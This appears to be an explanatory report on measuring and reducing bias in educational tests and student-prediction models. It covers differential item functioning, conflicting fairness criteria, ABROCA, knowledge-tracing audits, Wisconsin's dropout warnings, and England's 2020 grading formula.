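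- **C, large:** the value is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly greater than 1.

The example is in category B if it passes the significance test. Lin and Steedle give the usual formula in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*. It compares the reference group's number of right answers with the number expected if the groups did equally well. Here the result is about 4.3, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With half as many students in every cell, the ratio would still be 1.625, but the test result would fall to about 1.9 and the question would move to category A.

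Small groups are therefore hard to protect with this method. The ACT, an American college admissions test, requires at least 200 students in each group. When trying out new questions, its developers reach that number by combining Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American students into a single "minority" group. Opposite effects on two minorities can then cancel out, as with the British council's "white" and "non-white" categories.

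When choosing test questions, ETS prefers those from category A. It allows one from category C only if the test plan requires it, an independent reviewer confirms that it was necessary, and the test's makers explain in writing why the difference is not unfair. If a question is found to be in category C after students have taken the test, people who did not work on the test review it, and ETS must drop it from the scores if they judge that it may be unfair.

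### Bias that a whole test shares

Because the check matches students on the test's own total, it cannot detect a bias that affects every question equally. Suppose a maths exam uses such dense English that each second-language student loses ten marks out of 100, spread evenly over the paper. One who would otherwise score 60 gets 50. The check compares that student with first-language students who also scored 50 but whose maths is weaker. The two groups do about equally well on each question, so the check flags nothing.

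ETS partly addresses this circularity by running the analysis twice, removing questions with high values from the matching score before matching the students again. This helps when a few questions are unfair, but if all of them share the same bias, the first run won't flag any for removal. Zieky acknowledges this concern and relies on separate evidence that the total scores are valid. A total score used to train a model can therefore be a biased label even if every question passed.

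The check also needs each student's answer to each question. Harbour's table holds only final school grades, so the college would have to ask the exam boards for their results.

### Why flagged questions are hard to explain

A flag shows that two matched groups performed differently on a question, but not why. Zieky describes a maths test with many algebra questions and only a few on geometry. Its total score mostly reflects algebra, so students with equal totals may differ in geometry, and a fair geometry question can be flagged. Whether a question is fair also depends on the purpose of the test. Women may find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same total score do. The question would be fair in a licensing exam for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but perhaps not in a test of general knowledge.

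Human reviewers struggle to explain why some test questions are flagged for possible bias. Before any student tries a new ACT question, reviewers check it for content that might offend some groups or be less familiar to them. In data from 2019 and 2020 covering about 10,000 questions, roughly 94% fell into category A (negligible difference) when analysts compared students by sex or by race. A diverse panel of experts examines the flagged questions, and Lin and Steedle report that "practically none" of these reviews find a reason for bias. Some of the flagged maths questions contain only numbers and symbols.

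Some flags may be due to chance. When Lin and Steedle simulated tests with no biased questions, the procedure still put an average of under 4% of questions in category B or C. Only about 6% of real questions were flagged in each comparison, so a sizeable share of those flags could be false alarms. Lin and Steedle conclude that a question with a slight to moderate flag can reasonably be kept when reviewers find nothing wrong with it. This is defensible, but a panel's failure to find a cause is weak evidence that there isn't one. The ACT also has a practical reason to keep questions, because rejecting too many can mean losing a whole reading passage.

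In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, 39 trained reviewers examined 75 questions whose flaws the researchers already knew, and they identified cultural flaws more accurately than technical ones. But recognising objectionable content is different from predicting who will get a question wrong. A question that demeans a group can be equally hard for everyone, so sensitivity review may catch representational harm that DIF analysis misses.

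Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, tried to predict a question's differential item functioning (DIF) from its wording alone. They trained language models on most of a set of 42,180 English and maths questions from American state tests, then tested them on questions held back from training. The predictions explained 32% of the variation in DIF values for girls compared with boys, 11% for Black compared with White students, 8% for English learners compared with fluent speakers, and 4% for Native American compared with White students. The predictions were weakest for the group with the least data, although one hoped-for use of the method is to check questions for groups too small for the ordinary check.

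Many of the words linked to DIF came from the subject being tested. Words such as "summarize" tended to appear in writing questions, which favoured girls. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may simply write better than boys with the same total score, as in the geometry example, and that this may be why reviewers so often find nothing to correct. Other associations look more suspicious, such as the names John, Karen and Aaron, which tended to appear in questions that favoured White students. These are only correlations, though, so changing the names might not change the results.

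### Questions written by AI

Language models now write test questions too, but recent studies offer little evidence on whether those questions are fair to different demographic groups. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 22 multiple-choice questions for a university course and gave them to 45 students. Their differential item functioning (DIF) analysis flagged two questions, but it compared high scorers with low scorers rather than demographic groups such as women and men, so it could not show whether the questions disadvantaged any of those groups. A sample of 45 students would also be too small to show this.

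*Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) compares tests written by ChatGPT with validated tests written by human experts. It concludes that AI-written tests can match human-written ones, but its estimates don't support this well. Five questions had to be left out of the analysis because every student gave the same answer. For ten of the remaining 17, the estimates imply that stronger students were more likely to answer wrongly, which Wróblewska and colleagues call a red flag. The paper leaves differential item functioning (DIF) and stereotypes to later research.

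Test makers also cannot safely rely on a language model to predict how hard their questions will be. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels* (2026) compared models' judgements with real results from a large reading and writing test. The best model, GPT-4.1, had an agreement score of 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. The study did not look at demographic groups, but a model that misjudges how hard a question is for students in general is unlikely to predict reliably which group will find it harder. AI-written questions therefore need the same trials with real students as any others, with enough students from each group to check for bias.

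## How is a predictive model tested for unequal treatment of student groups?

An auditor runs the model on past students whose outcomes the college already knows, counts the right and wrong predictions for each demographic group, and compares the results. Deciding which results should match is harder, because when one group drops out more often than another, no realistic model can give both groups equal results on every reasonable measure.

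Suppose a model predicts dropout for two groups of 1,000 students each. In both groups it flags 80% of the students who leave and 10% of those who stay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who leave | 400 | 200 |
| Leavers flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Stayers flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 38% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 84% | 67% |

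Each of the usual measures has a fairness criterion built on it:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates.
- The true positive rate is the share of leavers that the model flags. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates.
- The false positive rate is the share of stayers that the model flags. Equalised odds requires both this rate and the true positive rate to be equal.
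- Precision is the share of flagged students who do leave. Predictive parity requires equal precision.
- Calibration concerns the risk score behind the flag. If the scores are calibrated within groups, 70% of the students with a score of 70% leave, whichever group they belong to.

The model in the table satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it fails statistical parity and predictive parity. A third of the flags in group B are false alarms, compared with about a sixth in group A.

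A model can be calibrated for two groups of students and still have higher precision in one of them. For example, if a college flags every student who scores above 50%, most of the flagged students might score around 90% in one group and around 60% in the other. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the flags will be right more often in the first group.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the measures. With p as the base rate, it can take this form:

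false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

For group B this gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, as in the table. If the college required 84% precision in group B while still catching 80% of the leavers, the false positive rate in that group would have to fall to 3.75%. Students who were going to stay would then be almost three times as likely to get a false alarm in group A as in group B. Removing the gap in precision creates a gap in false positive rates, and the same happens for any two groups with different base rates.

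Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The software's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a high-risk rating that was equally accurate for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

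*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Applied to students, its three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of leavers is the same in both groups, and that the average score of stayers is the same in both groups. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. The paper's own examples come from courts, advertising and medicine.

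A little algebra shows why. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let L be the average score of leavers and S the average score of stayers, and suppose both are the same in the two groups:

Group A: 0.4L + 0.6S = 0.4

Group B: 0.2L + 0.8S = 0.2

The only solution is L = 1 and S = 0, where every leaver gets a score of 100% and every stayer gets 0%. No dropout model comes close to that. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. The result also applies to a human adviser who puts a number on each student's risk.

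A model can meet any two of the three conditions without the third. For example, calibrated scores could average 10% for stayers in both groups, as long as leavers averaged 85% in group A and 60% in group B.

### Choosing a criterion by what a flag leads to

The theorems don't determine which criterion a college should give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. A sensible way to decide, which Chouldechova points to, is to ask whether a high-risk rating brings a penalty or a benefit.

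If flagged students get free tutoring, the students harmed are those who drop out without having been flagged, so the auditor should compare true positive rates between groups. If a flag leads to something unwelcome, such as pressure to switch to an easier course, false positive rates matter more. If advisers read the score as a probability and use their own judgement, calibration matters most, because otherwise the same score can correspond to different dropout probabilities in different groups. Statistical parity can be appropriate in admissions, where law or policy may call for equal admission rates. It is hard to justify for dropout prediction, since it would require flagging equal shares of groups A and B when twice as many students in group A leave.

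Real flags often have several of these effects at once. A meeting with an adviser may help a student but also make them feel singled out. It takes up a slot too, so a false alarm for one student can leave another without a meeting.

A model that fails a statistical test of fairness can still help students. *Inside the Black Box* gives the example of a model that predicts worse outcomes for students from racial minorities. The model is unfair by one statistical definition, but a college could use its predictions to give those students more financial aid.

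Readers of published audits should check which outcome counts as "positive". McConvey and colleagues count a prediction of success as positive, so their false positives are struggling students whom the model misses. Most dropout studies would call those false negatives.

### ROC curves and ABROCA

All the rates above depend on the cut-off. A college that flags students with scores above 30% will catch more leavers and raise more false alarms than one that uses 60%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks leavers above stayers.

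The simplest comparison is to calculate the AUC for each group and subtract. But two curves can enclose the same area and have different shapes. Here are points on two invented curves, with straight lines between them:

| False positive rate | Group A leavers caught | Group B leavers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 70% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both AUCs are 0.70, so their difference is zero. But if a college accepts a 20% false positive rate, the model would identify a far larger share of the leavers in group A than in group B. At 40%, it would identify a larger share in group B.

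Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed a measure that does not let such differences cancel out. ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, adds up the gap between the curves wherever it occurs and whichever group is ahead:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1

Here ROC_A(x) is the true positive rate in group A when its false positive rate is x. In the invented example, ABROCA is about 0.067. It would be zero if the curves were identical.

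ABROCA has become popular in education research, but it has two limitations. Taking the absolute value hides which group is worse off, so an auditor also needs each group's AUC. More seriously, a ROC curve depends only on how the model ranks students within a group. If a model added 20 points to every first-generation student's score, their ROC curve and ABROCA would not change, but a college using one cut-off for everybody would flag many more of them. An auditor should therefore report error rates at the actual cut-off alongside ABROCA.

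### How chance inflates ABROCA

Even a model that treats both groups equally will have an ABROCA above zero in any real sample, because the two groups' ROC curves will never match exactly. ABROCA counts every gap between the curves as positive, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out.

Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this effect by simulation. They created two groups with a true AUC of 0.8, fitted a simple model, calculated ABROCA on held-out test data, and repeated the process 1,000 times for each sample size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500, and 0.03 with 1,000, even though the true value was always zero. ABROCA was higher still when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, as is common in dropout prediction.

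When the true AUCs are far apart, ABROCA settles near the difference between them as the sample grows. The inflation is worst when the AUCs are similar, which is also when ABROCA is supposed to reveal differences that subtracting AUCs would miss. The simulations used normally distributed data, so the exact figures may not apply to a particular college, but the inflation will still occur. An ABROCA of 0.04 on a few hundred students is therefore no evidence of bias.

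Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, developed a significance test. None of the standard distributions that Borchers tried fitted ABROCA, so the test builds its own comparison from the data:

1. Calculate ABROCA for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the students, so that any link between group and performance is due to chance, and calculate ABROCA again.
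3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled value exceeds the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the gap is statistically significant.

This guards against false alarms, but it can easily miss real bias. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (a power of 0.8). With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, the test reached that level only when the AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were too few. When groups or outcomes were unbalanced, power was low even with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1.

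If Harbour College held back a fifth of its 10,000 records for testing, it would have 2,000 test cases, about eight of them from deaf students. It could not reliably detect a gap of 0.05 between any two groups, and it could learn almost nothing about deaf students. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions. Auditors who find no significant gap should also state how large a gap they could have detected, because otherwise "no evidence of bias" may only mean that the sample was small.

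### An audit of deep knowledge tracing

A learning app that uses knowledge tracing to decide when a student has practised enough may set the wrong exercises for groups whose answers it predicts less accurately. Most earlier audits looked at Bayesian knowledge tracing, an older method that updates the probability that a student has mastered a skill. The 2026 study *Accuracy Is Not Enough* looked at deep knowledge tracing, which uses neural networks.

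The researchers tested four designs. DKT processes a student's answers in order and keeps a running summary, while DKVMN stores its estimates for different concepts in a separate memory. SAKT and AKT both learn which past answers matter most for the next question, and AKT also learns each question's difficulty.

The researchers trained every design on two datasets, Eedi and OULAD. They used 15.9 million answers from 118,971 pupils in Eedi, with free-school-meal eligibility or related funding as the marker for poverty, and 166,875 assessment scores from 19,822 students in OULAD. They measured ABROCA on students who were not in the training data and checked each gap by shuffling group labels 200 times. They shuffled the labels by student rather than by answer because answers from the same student tend to be alike.

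| Design | Eedi: AUC | Eedi: poverty gap | Eedi: gender gap | OULAD: AUC | OULAD: gender gap | OULAD: deprivation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.840 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.841 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.839 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

On Eedi, all four designs predicted poorer pupils' answers less well, and none of the 200 shuffles produced a poverty gap as large as the real one. The gender gap was tiny. On OULAD, predictions were less accurate for women, and this gap remained significant for three of the four designs after the researchers allowed for having run 44 tests. The gap between students from more and less deprived areas was no larger than chance would produce. Finding little or no gender gap on one platform is therefore little evidence that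 the same will hold on another.

The OULAD result also depended on which pass mark the researchers used. About 96% of scores were above the official mark of 40, which left too few failures to analyse well, so they used 70 instead. When they repeated the audit with a mark of 60, the gender gap was no longer significant for any design. With a mark of 40, both the gender gap and the deprivation gap were nominally significant for all four designs. An auditor could have reported any of three conclusions from the same data, which is a good reason to choose the pass mark in advance and publish it.

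The Eedi finding is more robust. AKT was the most accurate design on that dataset and also had the largest poverty gap. Retraining it from different random starting points barely changed the gap. When the researchers removed only the part that learns question difficulty, AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.766 and the poverty gap fell from 0.023 to 0.018, in line with the other designs. So the part that made AKT more accurate also seems to have widened the gap.

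With AKT, the gap grew by about half a percentage point of AUC while overall AUC rose by four or five points, so poorer pupils probably got better predictions from AKT than from the other designs, but gained less than their classmates. A school that cares about the quality of each pupil's practice might reasonably prefer AKT despite the wider gap.

Gaps of around 0.02 are small, and the researchers do not claim that they harm anyone's learning. Showing harm would require a study of the decisions an app makes. But an average can hide larger gaps in individual skills. Across 195 maths skills with enough data, the median poverty gap for AKT was 0.029, compared with 0.018 from chance alone, and the largest was 0.122. At most 39 skills had gaps too large to attribute to chance, and the true number is probably lower because this check shuffled individual answers, which overstated the amount of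 independent evidence.

The gap also looks bigger when measured at a single cut-off. If an app treats a pupil as likely to succeed whenever the predicted chance is above 50%, the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate is about nine percentage points. Poorer pupils in the test data answered 53% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for other pupils, so their scores tend to be lower and fall below the cut-off more often. ABROCA does not measure this kind of difference. Also, 71% of Eedi pupils have no poverty record, and nobody knows whether the models treat them in the same way.

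### Earlier audits that found little bias

Zambrano and colleagues (2024) audited Bayesian knowledge tracing and software that detects careless mistakes. Borchers and Baker report that the performance of each was nearly equal across groups defined by race, gender, family income, special needs and whether pupils were still learning English.

This fits the later results better than it seems to. A gap of 0.018 is nearly equal performance by most standards, and the 2026 audit could distinguish it from zero only because it had more than 250,000 predictions for 1,702 poorer pupils. Borchers and Baker note that minority groups in recent audits more often number in the hundreds. Borchers adds that researchers who declared a model fair had typically not checked whether their samples were large enough to detect unfairness.

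Averaging over skills may also explain some of the earlier results. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* describes a 2025 audit of Bayesian knowledge tracing by Stinar and colleagues, who compared pupils of different reading ability on a commercial maths tutor. Overall bias was small, but it was much larger on particular skills. A reading-heavy topic could produce this pattern, and an auditor who looked only at overall bias would miss it.

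### Trying to repair a biased model

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes three points at which developers can try to reduce bias. They can change the data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the predictions afterwards. A college that buys its model from a vendor and cannot retrain it can only adjust the predictions.

Reweighting is a common way to change the data. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more, using a formula that *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) takes from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders:

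weight = (share of students in the group × share with the outcome) / share in the group with the outcome

At Harbour, 30% of students are from low-income families and 20% of all students dropped out. If dropping out were unrelated to income, 6% of students would be low-income dropouts, but the actual figure is 9%. Each low-income dropout's record therefore gets a weight of 6/9, or 0.67, while each better-off dropout's record gets 1.27. With all the weights applied, the dropout rate is 20% in both groups.

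Whether Harbour should use the weights depends on what happens to the students the model flags. If they are penalised, the weights stop the model from rating students as higher risk because others in their group left in the past. But if flagged students get help, the weights make the model underestimate the risk for low-income students, who do leave more often.

Reweighting made no noticeable difference for deep knowledge tracing. One likely reason is that reweighting evens out the groups' base rates, which mostly moves scores up or down, whereas ABROCA measures how well a model ranks cases within each group.

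The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict a student's group from the first network's internal signals, and the first is trained to prevent this. The second network's predictions were no better than chance by the end, so the method had apparently worked as designed, but the gaps remained. Across both methods, ABROCA changed by no more than 0.0015 in every case except AKT on OULAD, where the gender gap fell from 0.019 to 0.004 but AUC also fell, from 0.839 to 0.711. Even that reduction in the gap could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that the causes are in the data, such as noisier answers or less data for some groups, which neither method can correct.

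Fairness measures can improve because a model has become less accurate, since random guesses are equally bad for every group. Stinar and Bosch, in *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, applied four repair methods to models that predicted passes in Texas school tests. Fairness measures improved by 22% on average. But the original models were weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.62, and every repaired model scored between 0.38 and 0.53, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The gain in fairness is worth little if the predictions no longer identify who needs help. One method also altered the training data so that some students listed as female became Asian.

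McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of adjusting a model's predictions after training. They built a model like one an Ontario college had bought, then worked as if they had no access to its internals. Before any adjustment, the model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students, and it missed 56% of the international students who later struggled.

Two of the six methods widened the difference in flagging between domestic and international students. McConvey and colleagues had set both to treat the smaller group as disadvantaged and give it more predictions of success. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students it missed rose to 77%. When the researchers instead favoured the group predicted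 to succeed less often, one method narrowed the difference by almost half but missed more struggling domestic students, and the other had no effect.

A third method nearly equalised how often the model recognised successful women and men, but only by predicting success for almost everyone. As a result, the share of struggling women whom the model missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. A fourth achieved near-equal selection rates by flagging about half of all students, far more than the advisers could meet. The remaining two methods changed little. McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" to describe adjustments that improve the figures on a dashboard while students' chances of getting help stay the same or get worse. Their results come from one college and a copied model, so the exact numbers are only a guide, but a vendor's customer could make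 the same mistakes without noticing.

Unequal treatment can sometimes be reduced by correcting the model. In *Predicting Early Dropout*, Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021) built a calibrated model of university dropout with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, using only information available at enrolment. Its AUC and its treatment of students who dropped out were fairly even across groups, but its false positive measure was not. They reduced that disparity without losing calibration. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out combining calibration with both kinds of balance but not with one. Borchers and Baker mention a 2021 study in which Jiang and Pardos found that adversarial training gave the fairest of several grade prediction models, although Jiang and Pardos did not assess whether that model was fair enough.

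Gardner and colleagues also found no strict trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the models they compared, so a developer may be able to choose a fairer model without losing accuracy. Adjusting scores can correct a model that rates a whole group too high or too low, but it cannot add information that the model lacks about a group. More or better data is usually the better remedy for that problem. For this reason, Kizilcec and Lee recommend in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) that developers include extra students from under-represented groups.

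### Can a model be fair in an unjust school system?

Some researchers think that comparing error rates misses the main problem. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argue that a model can perform equally well for every group and still help to maintain an unjust school system. They criticise Kizilcec and Lee for assuming that educational software is generally beneficial and that the remaining task is to share its benefits fairly.

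Part of Madaio and colleagues' argument concerns the outcomes that models learn to predict. If years of poor funding and harsh discipline have driven Black students out of school, a model may predict their dropout accurately, but its predictions reflect the effects of that treatment. They argue that even if someone had checked the formula behind the 2020 British exam grades for equal performance across groups, it would still have based students' grades on past results, and so passed old disadvantages on to new students. Similarly, a remote exam proctoring system could detect every face equally well and still flag the movements of a disabled student, or a parent with a child in the room, as signs of cheating.

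They also doubt that prediction helps, because a college can know that a student may leave without knowing how to prevent it. They too warn that an "at risk" label can be self-fulfilling. They want researchers to ask whether such models should exist, and to give affected communities the power to reject them.

The argument is stronger against treating a fairness test as permission to use a model than against the tests themselves. Madaio and colleagues accept that finding performance gaps between groups "may be a good start", and their own examples include facial recognition that works worse for women and people of colour, which researchers discovered by making such comparisons. They also provide little data on how often a risk flag harms a student, or on how students fare at colleges where advisers rely on their own impressions instead of a model.

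Kizilcec and Lee write that algorithms are not "silver bullets" and that bias can enter at every step, from measurement to the action a school takes, so they don't claim that better statistics would be enough either. McConvey and colleagues see the technical and structural explanations as compatible. In their study, a crude rule about group size explains why two fixes backfired, while tight budgets and restrictive contracts explain why a college would adjust a vendor's predictions at all.

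A model could have equal error rates for Harbour's low-income and better-off students while bursaries still arrived late. The most useful figures for discovering this problem are the dropout rates, 30% for low-income students and 16% for better-off students, which all the fairness criteria take as given. An auditor who reports these rates and asks the college to explain the difference might find the late bursaries. Paying them on time may help students more than any change to the model.

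## What have audits of systems used on real students found?

Audits have found large differences between groups, though the algorithm was not always the main cause. In the Dutch student-finance agency's fraud checks, the widest difference arose when staff chose whom to visit, after the algorithm had run. In Wisconsin, researchers could not establish that dropout warnings helped any students. These two systems and the formula behind England's 2020 exam grades each affected hundreds of thousands of students. For American colleges, the best evidence comes from models that researchers built to resemble the ones colleges use.

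### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction gave schools a score from 0 to 100 for each middle-school pupil, meant as the chance that the pupil would finish high school on time. It calculated the scores from more than 40 features, including test results, family income and race. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that it labelled pupils by comparing each score, with a margin of error of usually about three points, to a cutoff of 78.5. A pupil was high risk if the whole range fell below the cutoff, low risk if it fell above, and moderate risk otherwise. A pupil on 70 would be high risk, one on 77 moderate and one on 85 low.

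In 2023 an investigation by the news site The Markup drew attention to the system's use of race. PBS Wisconsin reported that the department defended the system as using the past to predict the future so that schools could change course in the present. A civil-rights lawyer told The Markup (2023) that American law lets a government use race only where this is closely tailored to a compelling interest. The Markup commented that preventing dropout sounds like such an interest, but only if the system worked.

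Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether it did. Using the department's own data and models, they followed about 215,000 pupils from their eighth-grade scores to graduation. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The labels therefore sorted pupils by risk, but most high-risk pupils still graduated on time.

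The scores were too pessimistic for everyone, and more so for White pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. The department told schools on its website that a score of 60 meant a 60% chance. A school that worked up its list from the lowest score would reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out. The same pattern held for better-off pupils and those without disabilities. The scores were therefore more accurate for disadvantaged groups, which could have placed those pupils later in line for help. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gaps in graduation.

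#### Did the warnings change who graduated?

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether a high-risk label affected graduation by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. Simply comparing labelled and unlabelled pupils wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because the labelled pupils were at higher risk to begin with. A pupil whose upper score was 78.4 got a high-risk label, and one whose upper score was 78.6 got a moderate one. Pupils this close to the cut-off are almost identical in other respects, so if those labelled high-risk graduate more often, the label is the likely reason.

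Being classed as high rather than moderate risk raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6. Being classed as moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to be included in the first comparison, and the second included 2,746.

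The Markup summed this up by writing that the label "may not have helped students at all". That is a fair reading of the interval, but the best single estimate is a gain of five points, which would be a big success for something as cheap as a label. Five points is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. The result also makes a large self-fulfilling harm from the risk label look unlikely for pupils near the cut-offs, although the study provides little evidence about pupils with very low scores.

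#### Would a list of schools have done as well?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They looked at the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high risk. Of the pupils in the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

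Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so a list of 11% of them would have roughly 7,150 names. The full model's list would include about 500 more pupils who were not going to graduate on time than the other list. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference hardly matters. If help raises anyone's chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping the pupils on either list would produce about 360 extra graduates, because neither list includes pupils who were almost certain to graduate.

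The argument assumes that help works equally well for pupils on both lists. If tutoring did most for the pupils furthest behind, the individual list would be better. Perdomo and colleagues suspect the opposite, since pupils on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores and so were closer to graduating, but they had no data on which pupils respond best. They did find that the school-level list overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of the pupils they tested were not on that list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

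Targeting schools allows help that an individual label can't direct, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's 500 or so high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. More than two thirds of their pupils were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. A list of schools would be easier to explain to parents, but it would not take race out of the decision, because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated and the school-level model used their racial makeup as a feature. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds in a place like New York City, where poverty and schooling may be distributed differently.

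The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the department described this as a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs, and did not mention bias. In August 2026 the scores were still unavailable and the department was still evaluating the system's future.

### Predicting success at American colleges

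Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, in *Inside the Black Box*, did not have access to any college's system. They trained four common types of model on the national ELS:2002 survey, using 27 features that such systems often include. The models predicted which students at four-year colleges would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to leave high school. These are the results for one type, a random forest, which combines many decision trees:

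| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates predicted to fail | Non-graduates predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

Gándara and colleagues conclude that the models are less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, but combining their error rates with the graduation rates shows that the model was right for about three quarters of students in every group, and slightly less often for White students than for the others. The groups differed in the type of error. The model greatly overestimated how many White and Asian students would graduate. Its predicted graduation rates for Black and Hispanic students were close to the true rates, but it wrongly predicted that a larger share of the eventual graduates in these groups would not graduate.

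A college that rejects applicants the model predicts will fail harms capable Black and Hispanic applicants most. If it instead offers tutoring to the students predicted to fail, it will miss about two thirds of the White students and one third of the Black students who need it.

Gándara and colleagues tried four repairs:

- Reweighting made little difference.
- A method that alters features such as native language, so that they reveal less about race, reduced unfairness noticeably for Black students.
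- A method that builds a fairness constraint into training reduced the gaps most, though it did not close them.
- A method that trains a second model to correct the first narrowed the gaps in error rates but not the gap in how often each group was predicted to succeed.

The first three fairness repairs lowered accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. The fourth raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising, and someone should reproduce that result before a college relies on it.

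The methods for reducing bias required students to be in two groups, so Gándara and colleagues combined Black, Hispanic and multiracial students into one. This hid that the models treated Black students worse than Hispanic students on some measures. The study did not test any college's or vendor's product, so none of them has had to respond to it. It is good evidence of what usually happens when a college fits a standard model to standard data, but it did not examine what advisers do with the predictions.

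### England's 2020 exam grades

When the government cancelled exams in March 2020, the regulator Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator did not simply use the teachers' grades. At A level, the exams that decide university places, the share of top A* grades would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Some schools had also graded more generously than others.

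Ofqual's formula predicted how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. It started from the school's past results in that subject and adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Grades were then given out in order of the students' ranking. If the formula predicted three A grades among 30 chemistry students, the top three in the ranking would get them, even if the teacher thought six deserved one.

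A strong student at a school with weak past results could therefore get a lower grade because of the results of students who had left years before. Ofqual also decided that the formula would ignore any trend of improvement in a school's results, because it thought including one risked unfairness. A school that had recently improved therefore benefited from its progress only to the extent that it showed in its students' earlier exam results.

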